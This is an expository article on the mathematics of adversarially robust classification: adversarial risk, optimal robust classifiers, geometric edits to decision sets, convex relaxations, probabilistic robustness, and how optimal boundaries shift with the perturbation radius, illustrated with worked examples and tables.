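# Algorithms for finding adversarially robust classifiers

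## Adversarial risk and the problem to be solved

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or a digit from 0 to 9 to a scanned image. An algorithm fits this rule to labelled examples, and engineers usually judge the result by how often it mislabels new examples of the same kind. An adversarially robust classifier must also give the right label when an opponent with knowledge of the classifier makes a small change to the input. If the classifier mislabels the changed input, that input is called an adversarial example.

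Neural networks failed this demand almost completely. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. Two of these networks erred on only about 1.6% of the test images. Yet the researchers could make the networks mislabel every training image by changing it slightly, typically by about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. By contrast, random noise about five times as large made the same networks err on at most 5% of the images.

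### Decision sets and three probabilities

Suppose a classifier assigns label 0 or 1 to each input, and an input is a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. The set A of points that it labels 1 describes the classifier completely, since it labels all other points 0, so training the classifier means choosing A. A is called the decision set, and its edge is called the decision boundary.

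The adversary may replace an input x with any x′ within distance r of x, where r is the perturbation radius (often written ε). The meaning of r depends on the norm used to measure distance. The Euclidean norm of a displacement z is its straight-line length, √(z₁² + … + z_d²). The maximum norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, max |zᵢ|, so an adversary with a maximum-norm radius r can shift every coordinate by r at once. When there are many coordinates, the Euclidean length of such a shift is much larger than r. On a 784-pixel MNIST image, a maximum-norm radius of 0.25 permits a Euclidean displacement of 0.25 × √784 = 7, whereas the changes that Szegedy and colleagues found for their two networks had a Euclidean length below 2.

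Now let x be a random input and y its true label. Three probabilities describe how good a decision set A is:

- Ordinary risk, R(A): the probability that x gets a label other than y.
- Adversarial risk, Rᵣ(A): the probability that some x′ within distance r of x gets a label other than y.
- Boundary volume, Bᵣ(A): the probability that some x′ within distance r of x gets a different label from x.

A second way of writing them makes the geometry visible. Let Aᶜ be the complement of A, and let Aʳ be A enlarged by r, meaning all points within distance r of A. Split the data distribution P into the part P₁ that carries true label 1 and the part P₀ that carries true label 0. With this notation Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, writes the two risks as masses of sets, and boundary volume has a similar form:

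R(A) = P₁(Aᶜ) + P₀(A)

Rᵣ(A) = P₁((Aᶜ)ʳ) + P₀(Aʳ)

Bᵣ(A) = P(Aʳ ∩ (Aᶜ)ʳ)

The adversary in effect enlarges the region on each side of the boundary by r, so the two regions overlap in a band around the boundary. Boundary volume is the mass of that band.

The probabilities in these formulas may be undefined, because enlarging a Borel set can produce a set that is not Borel. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) proves that for every radius, some Borel set A has such an enlargement Aʳ. In *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) avoid this problem by using a slightly larger family of sets that is closed under enlargement.

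Papers also define a successful attack differently. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) gives three definitions. Adversarial risk, as defined above, compares the classifier's label for the moved input with the true label of the original. Boundary volume compares it with the label the classifier gave the original. The third definition counts an attack as successful if the classifier's label is wrong for the moved input itself. The three agree wherever small moves never change the true class and the classifier is right about the original. They differ when the two classes lie within r of each other, because adversarial risk then counts a changed label as an error even if the move changed the input's true class.

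Researchers report clean accuracy and robust accuracy on a finite test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share of inputs it labels correctly under a specified attack. An attack can fail to find a perturbation that causes an error even when one exists, so robust accuracy tends to overestimate one minus the adversarial risk.

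### Islands of the wrong label

A classifier can have low ordinary risk but high adversarial risk. For example, suppose inputs are uniformly distributed on a unit square and every point belongs to class 1. A classifier is correct everywhere except in 100 discs of radius 0.001, centred on a grid with a spacing of 0.1, where it outputs 0. The discs cover about 0.03% of the square, so a test on 10,000 random points would find about three errors. If an adversary can move each point by up to r = 0.04, it can cause an error at every point within 0.041 of the centre of a disc. These larger discs have 41² = 1,681 times the area of the original ones, so the adversarial risk is about 53%. At r = 0.07, it reaches 100%.

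The effect gets worse in higher dimensions. In d dimensions, an island of radius s makes a region (1 + r/s)ᵈ times its own volume vulnerable to attack, a factor of about a thousand when s = r and d = 10. Relabelling the islands would hardly change the ordinary risk but would reduce the adversarial risk in the square to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets", perhaps as densely spread as the rational numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) turns this analogy into a classifier that separates positive from negative real numbers correctly, except that it misclassifies every rational number. A random real number is irrational with probability one, so the classifier's ordinary risk is zero. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every point, so its adversarial risk is one at any positive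 radius. The paper also raises the question of why a neural network would learn such a strange rule.

Adversarial examples probably occupy broad regions rather than isolated islands. When Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved an image steadily in a damaging direction, the wrong label persisted over long unbroken stretches. Their explanation applies even to a linear classifier, which has no such islands and labels x by the sign of w·x + b. An adversary with maximum-norm radius r can add or subtract r in every coordinate, following the signs of the weights, and so shift the score by r(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). This sum of d small terms can easily exceed the original score. Logistic regression, a linear method, had an error rate of 1.6% when telling 3s from 7s in MNIST, and 99% under attack at r = 0.25.

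A linear classifier has a flat boundary, and here that boundary passes too close to nearly all the images. Whether it is too close depends heavily on the norm. If the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution and distance is Euclidean, a flat boundary has a boundary volume of at most about 0.8r, regardless of the number of coordinates. In that setting, folding the boundary increases the boundary volume. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, give the example of a classifier that outputs the sign of a product of coordinates. With 100 coordinates and r = 0.01, its boundary volume is about 55%, compared with 0.8% for a single flat boundary through the centre. The islands are best taken as an illustration of how the two risks can differ, not as a description of the inside of a trained network.

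### Splitting adversarial risk in two

Adversarial risk never exceeds ordinary risk plus boundary volume. To see this, suppose the adversary succeeds, so that some x′ within r of x gets a label other than y. If the classifier already mislabels x, this case is part of the ordinary risk. If it labels x correctly, then x and x′ have different labels, and x lies within r of a point with a different label, which is the event in the definition of boundary volume. No other case is possible, and therefore

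Rᵣ(A) ≤ R(A) + Bᵣ(A).

The inequality becomes an equation if the second term includes only those points near the boundary that the classifier labels correctly. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) built a training method on that exact version. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021) gave a related geometric interpretation, in which minimizing adversarial risk is the same as minimizing ordinary risk plus a "nonlocal perimeter", a penalty on the size of the boundary that accounts for the data around it. Boundary volume is cruder than the exact term but has the practical advantage of depending only on the decision set and the distribution of inputs, not on the true labels.

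Is it too crude? A two-sided bound settles that. Let L be the Bayes risk, the lowest ordinary risk that any classifier can have on the given distribution. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, proved that for every classifier, every distribution and every radius

½ [R(A) − L + Bᵣ(A)] ≤ Rᵣ(A) − L ≤ R(A) − L + Bᵣ(A).

The proof considers each point x separately and has two cases. Let η(x) be the probability that an input at x has true label 1, and let Δ = |η(x) − ½|. The best guess at x is then wrong with probability ½ − Δ.

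- If the classifier gives one label throughout the ball of radius r around x, the adversary can do nothing. The excess over the best guess is 2Δ if the classifier has chosen the less likely label and 0 otherwise, exactly as without an adversary.
- If both labels occur in the ball, the adversary always wins. The loss is 1 and the excess is ½ + Δ. The sum of ordinary excess and boundary volume contributes either 1 or 1 + 2Δ at such a point, and ½ + Δ is never more than that sum and never less than half of it.

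Averaging over x gives the theorem. The factor of one half is needed when the true labels near the boundary are equally likely to be either class, because the classifier would have misclassified half of those cases anyway. Up to a factor of two, a low adversarial excess is equivalent to a low ordinary excess together with a small boundary volume, so an algorithm can pursue those two goals instead. Zhang, Peng and Yang use the theorem to work out how fast any learner's risk can fall as the amount of data grows.

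### Three yardsticks

A statement that an algorithm is "nearly optimal" means little until one knows the standard of comparison, and the literature uses three.

The Bayes risk L is the simplest. The Bayes classifier attains it by giving each point its more probable label, so its decision set is {x : η(x) > ½}. But L does not depend on the adversary, and sometimes no robust classifier can attain it. In an example from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, inputs are distributed uniformly on the interval from 0 to 1, and the true label alternates between 0 and 1 in stripes of width r. The Bayes classifier reproduces the stripes, so its ordinary risk is 0, but its adversarial risk is 1 because the adversary can move any point to one with the other label. A classifier that labels every point 1 has ordinary and adversarial risk ½.

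No classifier can achieve an adversarial risk below ½ here. A point x in one stripe and the point x + r in the next have different true labels, and the adversary can present x to the classifier whichever of the two was the original point. Whatever label the classifier gives x is therefore wrong for one of them.

This brings in the lowest possible adversarial risk, Lᵣ. A classifier that attains it is an optimal robust classifier, or in many papers an "adversarial Bayes classifier", and Awasthi and colleagues established general conditions under which one exists. The two standards fit together in an identity:

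Rᵣ(A) − L = [Rᵣ(A) − Lᵣ] + [Lᵣ − L].

A better algorithm can shrink the first bracketed term. The second is the additional risk due to the presence of an adversary, and no algorithm can lower it, even with complete knowledge of the distribution. In the stripes example, this second term is ½.

The third standard is the best risk within a model class, a restricted family of classifiers such as the halfspaces, which have a single flat boundary. Lange and Vasilyan write opt for the ordinary risk of the best halfspace. They look for a classifier with risk at most opt + O(ε), where ε is a slack that the user chooses, and with a boundary volume of the order of r + ε. This is called agnostic learning because the learner must do about as well as the best halfspace, without assuming that any halfspace fits the data well. With ten stripes and r = 0.1, the best single cut classifies six stripes correctly,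 so opt is 0.4 and a learner could meet this standard while misclassifying 40% of the inputs even without an adversary.

### The min-max problem

All this leads to one optimization problem. Given data and a radius r, find the decision set that minimizes Rᵣ(A). For neural networks, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in the form that most later work has used:

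minimize over θ: E [ max over ‖z‖ ≤ r of Loss(θ, x + z, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and E for the average over the data. The adversary solves the inner maximization by finding the most damaging change to a given input, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing the θ that makes the resulting average loss smallest. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average of the maximized loss is the adversarial risk. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

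Ordinary training has no inner problem, but the deeper difference is that ordinary risk is a sum of separate contributions, one for each point. The best label at x depends only on η(x), so the Bayes classifier has a one-line formula. Awasthi and colleagues stress that the adversarial loss at x depends on the labels of the entire ball around x, so changing the label of one small patch can change the loss at every point within r of it. Choosing the best label separately at each point can therefore lead to a high adversarial risk, and in the stripes example it leads to the highest possible. Even changing labels on a set of probability zero can affect the adversarial risk, as the classifier that fails on the rationals shows.

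The amount of computation required also rises. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) studies ReLU networks, which combine sums and multiplications by constants with the function max(0, t). Deciding whether such a network has an adversarial example near a given input is NP-complete. A proposed example is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Deciding whether any choice of parameters makes the network robust, meaning that all points near an input get the same label as the input, is harder still, even for a single input. This problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that complexity theorists believe to be strictly larger than NP. These are worst-case results, proved using networks built to compute logical formulas, and a network trained on images may be much easier to handle.

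A last difficulty is the choice of loss. The loss that counts errors is always 0 or 1, so it has no slope to follow, and in practice trainers minimize a smooth surrogate such as the logistic loss. In ordinary training, for a wide range of convex surrogates, driving the surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the ordinary risk to the Bayes risk. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) cites a proof that, with an adversary, no convex loss has this property for every distribution.

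The stripes show that a classifier can nearly minimize the surrogate loss and still have high adversarial risk. Suppose a classifier assigns a score of +0.001 to points on the stripes of class 1 and −0.001 to points on the others, and predicts label 1 when the score is positive. Because all the scores are close to zero, the adversary can barely raise the logistic loss, and the average loss is very close to the lowest attainable value. But the classifier predicts the same labels as the Bayes classifier, so its adversarial risk is 1, although ½ is possible. Shrinking the scores further brings the surrogate loss arbitrarily close to its minimum without changing the adversarial risk.

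Frank reports that when the inputs have a probability density, convex losses fail in this way exactly when the optimal robust classifier is not essentially unique. Two optimal sets count as the same if every set between their intersection and their union is also optimal. In the stripes example, the optimal classifier is not essentially unique, because "always 0" and "always 1" are both optimal but the striped Bayes set, which lies between them, is the worst choice available.

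## Local changes to a decision set that lower adversarial risk

The adversarial risk of a decision set A is Rᵣ(A) = P₀(Aʳ) + P₁((Aᶜ)ʳ), which depends on A only through the enlarged sets Aʳ and (Aᶜ)ʳ. One can therefore calculate exactly how a small change to A affects the risk. Some changes, such as deleting a thin spike, never raise the risk, whatever the distribution of the data.

### The nonlocal perimeter

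The enlarged set Aʳ contains A, so its class-0 mass splits into the mass inside A and the mass in a strip just outside. The class-1 mass of (Aᶜ)ʳ splits in the same way. With X \ Y for the part of X outside Y, the sum is

Rᵣ(A) = [P₀(A) + P₁(Aᶜ)] + [P₀(Aʳ \ A) + P₁((Aᶜ)ʳ \ Aᶜ)].

The first bracket is the ordinary risk R(A). Bungert and colleagues write the second as r·Perᵣ(A) and call Perᵣ(A) the nonlocal perimeter of A. It is the mass of data in two strips of width r, one on each side of the boundary, divided by r. Only class-0 points count in the outer strip and only class-1 points in the inner one. These are the points that the classifier labels correctly but the adversary can cause it to mislabel. Dividing by r gives a quantity similar to a length, because for small r the mass of a strip is roughly r times the length of the boundary times the density of the data along it.

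Unlike an ordinary perimeter, this one is zero for even a long, ragged boundary if the boundary stays more than r away from any data. It can also change when A is exchanged for its complement, because each strip is then weighed with the other class. Like an ordinary perimeter, it is zero for the empty set and the whole space, and usually smaller for a compact shape than for a ragged one. Researchers in image processing have long studied the same type of problem, in which one looks for a shape that stays close to a given shape Ω but has a short outline. If the two classes do not overlap and Ω is the region of class 1, the ordinary risk is exactly the mass of the region where A and Ω differ, so the two problems have the same form.

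### Removing spikes and filling holes

Let A⁻ʳ be the set of points whose entire ball of radius r lies in A. If such a point has true label 1, the adversary cannot cause it to be misclassified. Enlarging A⁻ʳ by r gives B = (A⁻ʳ)ʳ, the union of all r-balls contained in A. Awasthi and colleagues show that B is A without the points that lie in no such ball. This removes islands too small to hold an r-ball and spikes thinner than 2r, except for a sliver at the base of each spike. In image processing this operation is called an opening.

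It cannot raise the adversarial risk, and the argument takes one step for each class:

- B is part of A, so Bʳ is part of Aʳ. The class-0 points that the adversary can move into B are among those it could already move into A.
- Every safe point of A keeps its whole ball, since B consists of exactly these balls. No class-1 point loses its safety, and P₁((Bᶜ)ʳ) = P₁((Aᶜ)ʳ).

The risk therefore falls by P₀(Aʳ \ Bʳ), which may be zero. Applying the same edit to the complement gives the closing (Aʳ)⁻ʳ, which fills narrow cracks and small holes in A. The same proof applies with the classes exchanged.

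Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed over the unit square and r = 0.05 in Euclidean distance. The true label is 1 in the left half and 0 in the right. A classifier is correct except on a spike of label 1, 0.02 wide, that reaches 0.3 into the right half. The ordinary risk is the area of the spike, 0.6%. The adversary can also cause errors in a strip of width 0.05 on each side of the central boundary and in a margin around the spike, which brings the adversarial risk to 13.5%. The opening removes the spike because no disc of radius 0.05 fits inside it. Only a sliver about 0.001 deep remains at the base, where a disc can extend slightly into the spike. The ordinary risk drops to almost zero and the adversarial risk to 10%.

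Now suppose that the spike was correct, so its points belong to class 1. The adversarial risk before the edit is again 13.5%, because every point of the spike lies within 0.05 of points with each label, and the adversary can cause an error there whichever label is correct. The opening lowers the adversarial risk to 10.5% but raises the ordinary risk from 0 to 0.6%. It misclassifies the spike's points, which were already vulnerable to the adversary, but makes the points around them safe. Someone who cares about ordinary risk may not want this trade.

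Closings and openings lower the adversarial risk more in the previous section's examples. When the square of class 1 contains 100 tiny discs of the wrong label, a single closing at r = 0.04 reduces the risk from 53% to zero. In the stripes example, every stripe is too narrow to hold an interval of length 2r, so an opening removes all the stripes labelled 1 and turns the Bayes classifier into the optimal "always 0".

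These edits have limits as an algorithm. Neither depends on the true labels, so a wrongly labelled region survives if it is large enough to contain an r-ball. Repeating an opening changes nothing, since B is already a union of r-balls, so repetition cannot move the set gradually towards an optimal one. The edit is also hard to carry out on a neural network, because deciding whether a point stays in A means finding a nearby centre whose whole ball has label 1, and Marro and Lombardi's hardness result already applies to checking a single ball. So far the edits have mainly been used in proofs, though Awasthi and colleagues suggest that training methods could aim for the property that an opening creates. They call it pseudo-certifiable robustness, and it means that every point of A lies in some r-ball with label 1. A certificate at x is stricter because the ball centred at x must itself have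 a single label, and no classifier that uses both labels can satisfy this everywhere.

### Combining optimal sets

Two optimal robust classifiers can be merged without loss. Bungert and colleagues derive this from an inequality called submodularity, which holds for any two decision sets A and B:

Rᵣ(A ∪ B) + Rᵣ(A ∩ B) ≤ Rᵣ(A) + Rᵣ(B).

The inequality holds for each class separately. A point within r of the union is within r of A or of B, so (A ∪ B)ʳ = Aʳ ∪ Bʳ. A point within r of the intersection is within r of both, so (A ∩ B)ʳ is contained in Aʳ ∩ Bʳ. The two sets can differ, because a point can be close to A and to B without being close to any point they share. The class-0 masses of Aʳ ∪ Bʳ and Aʳ ∩ Bʳ have the same sum as those of Aʳ and Bʳ, which gives the inequality for class 0. The same reasoning applied to the complements gives it for class 1.

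If A and B are both optimal, the right side equals 2Lᵣ. Neither term on the left can be below Lᵣ, so both equal Lᵣ, and the union and intersection of A and B are also optimal. Taking unions of more and more optimal sets leads to a largest optimal set, and taking intersections leads to a smallest one. Each is unique up to sets of measure zero.

The smallest and largest solutions can differ greatly. Bungert and colleagues place four data points at the corners of a square of side 2r and give opposite corners the same label. The open discs of radius r around the points do not overlap, so any set that contains the two class-1 discs and avoids the two class-0 discs has zero adversarial risk, however jagged its edge. The smallest solution is the two class-1 discs, and the largest is everything outside the class-0 discs. In general, not every set between the smallest and largest solutions is optimal,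 as the stripes example showed.

### An exact convex relaxation

Searching over sets is awkward because no path of small steps leads from one label to the other. The usual remedy is to let the classifier give each point a number u(x) between 0 and 1 and to minimize a convex function of u, for which every local minimum is a global one. The danger is that the best u may not correspond to a good set. Bungert and colleagues found a relaxation without this defect. It minimizes

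J(u) = E|u(x) − y| + r·TVᵣ(u).

The first term is the L¹ distance between u and the labels. The second is a total variation, which measures how much u changes within distance r of the data:

r·TVᵣ(u) = ∫ (sup u − u) dP₀ + ∫ (u − inf u) dP₁,

where sup u and inf u are the highest and lowest values of u in the r-ball around the point. Adding the terms cancels the plain u and leaves

J(u) = ∫ sup u dP₀ + ∫ (1 − inf u) dP₁.

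J is convex because the highest value of an average of two functions is at most the average of their highest values. If u takes only the values 0 and 1, J(u) is the adversarial risk of the set where u = 1.

A set comes back out of u by thresholding. Choose t between 0 and 1 and let Aₜ be the set where u(x) ≥ t. For a class-0 point, the adversary succeeds against Aₜ when the ball contains a value of at least t, and the share of thresholds for which this happens is sup u. For a class-1 point, the share is 1 − inf u. Averaging over the data gives

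J(u) = ∫₀¹ Rᵣ(Aₜ) dt,

so J(u) is the average adversarial risk of the classifiers obtained from all thresholds. None of these risks can be below Lᵣ. At the minimum of J their average is no more than Lᵣ, because the relaxed problem includes all sets. Numbers that are all at least Lᵣ and average Lᵣ must equal it almost everywhere, and hence almost every threshold returns an optimal set.

The stripes show why the word "almost" matters. Let u equal 0.501 where the true label is 1 and 0.499 elsewhere. Then J(u) = 0.501, barely above the optimum of ½. Thresholding at ½ reproduces the stripes and gives an adversarial risk of 1, but only thresholds between 0.499 and 0.501 do this, so a threshold drawn at random gives an optimal classifier with probability 99.8%. Convex surrogate losses failed on this example because their threshold is fixed, and the relaxation avoids the failure by leaving the threshold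 free.

The size of the search space makes this method hard to use for images. J is convex as a function of u, which assigns a separate number to every point of the input space, but if a neural network computes u, J is generally not convex in the network's parameters. Bungert and colleagues say that several points must be settled before their results lead to a training algorithm. On a finite sample the problem is smaller, and exact solvers become possible.

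### Existence and the two kinds of ball

So far we have assumed that some set attains the lowest adversarial risk. This needs proof, because a sequence of sets with ever lower risk may have ever finer patterns and approach a function u with values such as ½, which is not a set. Bungert and colleagues show that the limit u minimizes the relaxed risk, then threshold it at a suitable t to obtain a set with the lowest adversarial risk. Their theorem covers distributions with a density as well as finite samples.

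They assume that the adversary can move a point by strictly less than r, that is, within an open ball. An enlarged set is then a union of open balls, so it is open and therefore Borel, which avoids the measurability problem of the previous section. Awasthi and colleagues treat closed balls, which include displacements of exactly r. They prove that an optimal set exists for every norm on d-dimensional space, provided that at least one of P₀ and P₁ has a density. The original conference paper omitted this condition, and the extended version corrects the error. Their proof uses the fact that a union of r-balls has a boundary of zero volume, which ensures that a limit of enlarged sets is still a set rather than a function with values between 0 and 1. The opening and closing then yield one optimal set that is a union of r-balls and another whose complement is a union of r-balls.

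Whether the balls are open or closed can change the lowest possible risk. Put a class-0 point at −1 and a class-1 point at 1, each with probability ½, and let r = 1. The open balls do not meet, so a boundary at 0 has zero risk. The closed balls share the point 0, and whatever its label, the adversary can move one of the two data points there and have it misclassified, so the lowest possible risk is ½. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim proved that the lowest risks for open and closed balls agree for all but countably many radii. *It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2026) cites this result in its survey of existence proofs.

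### How smooth the boundary can be

For Euclidean distance, Bungert and colleagues prove that for every radius and every distribution, including a finite sample, some optimal set has a smooth boundary, which is locally the graph of a C^(1,1/3) function. Not every optimal set has a smooth boundary, as the four discs show. The C^(1,1/3) condition means that the boundary has a tangent everywhere, and that the slope of the graph changes between two points by at most a constant times the cube root of their distance. The exponent 1/3 can probably be improved, but Bungert and colleagues expect that it cannot exceed 1.

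Openings and closings make the theorem on smooth boundaries plausible. After an opening, a ball of radius r touches each boundary point from inside, which rules out sharp outward corners. After a closing, a ball of radius r touches each boundary point from outside, which rules out sharp inward corners. A boundary with such balls on both sides cannot bend more tightly than a circle of radius r. But one edit can undo part of the other's effect, so a proof needs more than applying the two in succession. In the maximum norm the balls are cubes, and a boundary that follows them may have corners. The theorem therefore does not carry over directly to maximum-norm attacks, which most image experiments use.

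*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2022) shows that, under certain conditions, as r shrinks to zero, optimal robust classifiers approach a Bayes classifier with the smallest perimeter among all Bayes classifiers.

### Tolerating a few harmful perturbations

A worst-case adversary can exploit a single bad point in the ball, however unlikely anyone is to hit it by chance. In 2022 Robey, Chamon, Pappas and Hassani proposed a softer standard, probabilistically robust learning. It draws the perturbed input x′ at random, for instance uniformly from the r-ball around x, and counts an error only if more than a share p of the draws get the wrong label. If mₓ(A) is the probability that x′ falls in A, the risk is

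P₀{x : mₓ(A) > p} + P₁{x : mₓ(Aᶜ) > p}.

Bungert and colleagues noticed that a misclassified point can count as correct under this formula. If a thin spike of label 1 reaches a data point of class 0, the classifier mislabels that point, but the point still counts as correct when the spike fills less than a fraction p of the ball around it. This can happen because the set {x : mₓ(A) > p} need not contain A, whereas the enlarged set Aʳ always does. The spikes and islands that an opening would delete can therefore remain without raising the risk.

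The repair splits adversarial risk into ordinary risk and perimeter, and relaxes only the perimeter. The new risk is R(A) plus the probability that the classifier labels x correctly but more than a share p of its perturbations incorrectly, so a mislabelled point always counts. The difference from the original formula is large in high dimensions. In 10 dimensions, a mislabelled island of radius r/2 fills 1/1,024 of an r-ball. With p = 1%, the original formula ignores the island and the repaired one counts only the island itself, while a worst-case adversary can exploit it from a region 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times its volume.

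The existence of an optimal set is still unproved for the hard cut-off at p, and an example shows the difficulty. Suppose two data points of opposite class have overlapping balls, and p is 0.9 times the share of each ball that lies in the overlap. Assigning the whole overlap to either class puts the other point over the limit. A fine mixture of both labels, roughly half and half, keeps both points within the limit and has zero risk. However, there are infinitely many such mixtures, and they can approach a constant value between the two labels, which no threshold turns into an optimal set.

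Bungert and colleagues therefore replace the cut-off with a penalty Ψ(mₓ), and show that if Ψ is concave and never decreases, an optimal set exists and the softened perimeter is submodular. Their main choice is Ψ(t) = min(t/p, 1), which grows in proportion to the harmful share until that share reaches p. This penalty equals the average loss over the worst share p of perturbations, known in finance as conditional value at risk. As p tends to 0, the lowest attainable risk tends to Lᵣ. As p grows without limit, the risk with the penalty becomes the ordinary risk, while the risk with the cut-off tends to zero for every classifier and so no longer distinguishes good classifiers from bad ones.

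The convergence for small p applies to the value of the risk, but not necessarily to the classifiers. In one of the paper's examples, class-0 points x₁ and x₂ lie within r of each other on a line, with probabilities 2/5 and 1/5. The ball around a class-1 point x₃, which has probability 2/5, overlaps the ball around x₂ but not the one around x₁. Suppose a classifier assigns label 1 to the ball around x₃ and to the single point x₂. Random noise around x₁ hits x₂ with probability zero, so the limiting risk is 1/5, which is optimal. However, a worst-case adversary can move x₁ onto x₂, which raises the risk to 3/5. This mismatch disappears if the noise distribution also gives some probability to nearby data points.

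In training, the method draws 20 random perturbations per image and uses them to estimate the average of the worst losses. It then compares this average with the loss on the unmodified image and follows the gradient of the larger of the two. Bungert and colleagues compared the repaired version with the original on MNIST, with a maximum-norm radius of 0.3, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a radius of 8/255. The attack took ten gradient steps, and each figure is an average over three runs.

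| Data and p | Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under random noise | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | repaired | 99.28% | 99.22% | 14.20% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | original | 99.32% | 99.22% | 8.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | repaired | 90.43% | 88.70% | 11.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | original | 89.97% | 88.62% | 7.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | repaired | 80.65% | 78.13% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | original | 81.73% | 79.16% | 0.24% |

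Both versions perform well under random noise but badly under a real attack. A rough calculation suggests why. If the boundary is flat and all 784 pixels of an MNIST image have weights of equal size, only 1% of uniform perturbations shift the score by more than about 5% of the worst-case shift. Even with p = 1%, training then protects a strip about a twentieth as wide as the one an adversary can exploit. On CIFAR-10, the smallest p also gave the lowest clean accuracy, with no gain under attack. In addition, 20 draws are far too few to estimate the worst 1% of losses.

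The researchers also looked for the forgiven mistakes in trained networks. They randomly perturbed each CIFAR-10 image that a network misclassified, making 100 copies. For the great majority of these images, the network misclassified all 100 copies, but for some it classified most copies correctly, so the mistake lay in a region of mostly correct labels. In theory, an optimal set for the repaired risk cannot mislabel an image when practically all of its perturbations get the right label, but the repaired version showed no clear reduction in such images in practice. The researchers attribute this to estimating the worst losses from a small sample.

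## How the best boundary moves as the perturbation radius grows

When the perturbation radius r is 0, the optimal robust classifier is the Bayes classifier, but at larger radii there is usually no formula for it. García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, start from the Bayes boundary, gradually increase r and calculate how the boundary must move to stay optimal, which avoids a search over all decision sets. When the inputs are single numbers, each boundary point moves according to one ordinary differential equation.

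### The balance at a boundary point

Let w₁ and w₀ be the shares of the two classes and ρ₁ and ρ₀ their densities, so that P₁ has density w₁ρ₁ and P₀ has density w₀ρ₀. Suppose the optimal decision set A is a finite collection of intervals, each longer than 2r and more than 2r from the next. Take an interval whose right end is at b, and move this endpoint to the right by a tiny amount δ. This affects two groups of points:

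- The adversary can now push class-0 points near b + r into A, which adds w₀ρ₀(b + r)·δ to the adversarial risk.
- The adversary can no longer push class-1 points near b − r out of A, which subtracts w₁ρ₁(b − r)·δ.

If A is optimal, a small move in either direction cannot lower the risk, so the two amounts must be equal:

w₁ρ₁(b − r) = w₀ρ₀(b + r).

At a left endpoint a, the condition is w₁ρ₁(a + r) = w₀ρ₀(a − r). When r = 0, the conditions at left and right endpoints both reduce to w₁ρ₁ = w₀ρ₀, which holds at the edge of the Bayes classifier. When r > 0, each condition relates the densities at two points, a distance r on either side of the endpoint.

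As r grows, b has to move to preserve the equality. Differentiating both sides with respect to r and solving for the speed of b gives

db/dr = − [w₀ρ₀′(b + r) + w₁ρ₁′(b − r)] / [w₀ρ₀′(b + r) − w₁ρ₁′(b − r)].

The equation for each endpoint does not involve the other endpoints, and standard software can solve it. At r = 0, the numerator is the slope of the total density ρ = w₀ρ₀ + w₁ρ₁, and the denominator is positive because w₀ρ₀ rises above w₁ρ₁ at a right endpoint. As r increases from 0, the boundary therefore moves toward lower ρ, where fewer points lie within the adversary's reach.

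### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose class 1 makes up 75% of the data and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Class 0 makes up the other 25% and has mean 4 and the same variance. Taking logarithms in the balance condition gives (4 − 2r)(b − 2) = ln 3, so the classifier should output 1 to the left of

b = 2 + ln 3 / (4 − 2r).

| r | Optimal boundary b | Ordinary risk at b | Adversarial risk at b | Adversarial risk of the Bayes boundary |
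|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.27 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 2.37 | 0.020 | 0.055 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 2.55 | 0.022 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| 1.5 | 3.10 | 0.047 | 0.223 | 0.267 |
| 1.9 | 7.49 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.408 |

At r = 1, moving the boundary from the Bayes boundary at 2.27 to 2.55 lowers the adversarial risk from 0.134 to 0.127 and raises the ordinary risk from 0.019 to 0.022. At r = 1.5, the Bayes boundary has a higher adversarial risk than the constant classifier "always 1", whose risk is 0.25 at every radius. As r approaches 2, the optimal boundary tends to infinity and its advantage over "always 1" disappears.

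In this example, the boundary b is globally optimal for every r below 2. To see why, suppose the adversary shifts every class-1 point right by r and every class-0 point left by r. The shifted classes are normal with means r and 4 − r, and no classifier has a lower risk on them than their Bayes classifier, which is the cut at b. Its risk on the shifted data is exactly the adversarial risk of b on the original data. When r is 2 or more, the adversary can make the two means coincide, and no classifier has a lower adversarial risk than always predicting 1.

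The example also shows that the boundary moves downhill, toward lower total density, only at first. It reaches the point of lowest density, near 2.37, at about r = 0.5. As r grows further, the boundary keeps moving in the same direction, into higher density, because the balance condition depends on the densities at b − r and b + r, not on the density at b.

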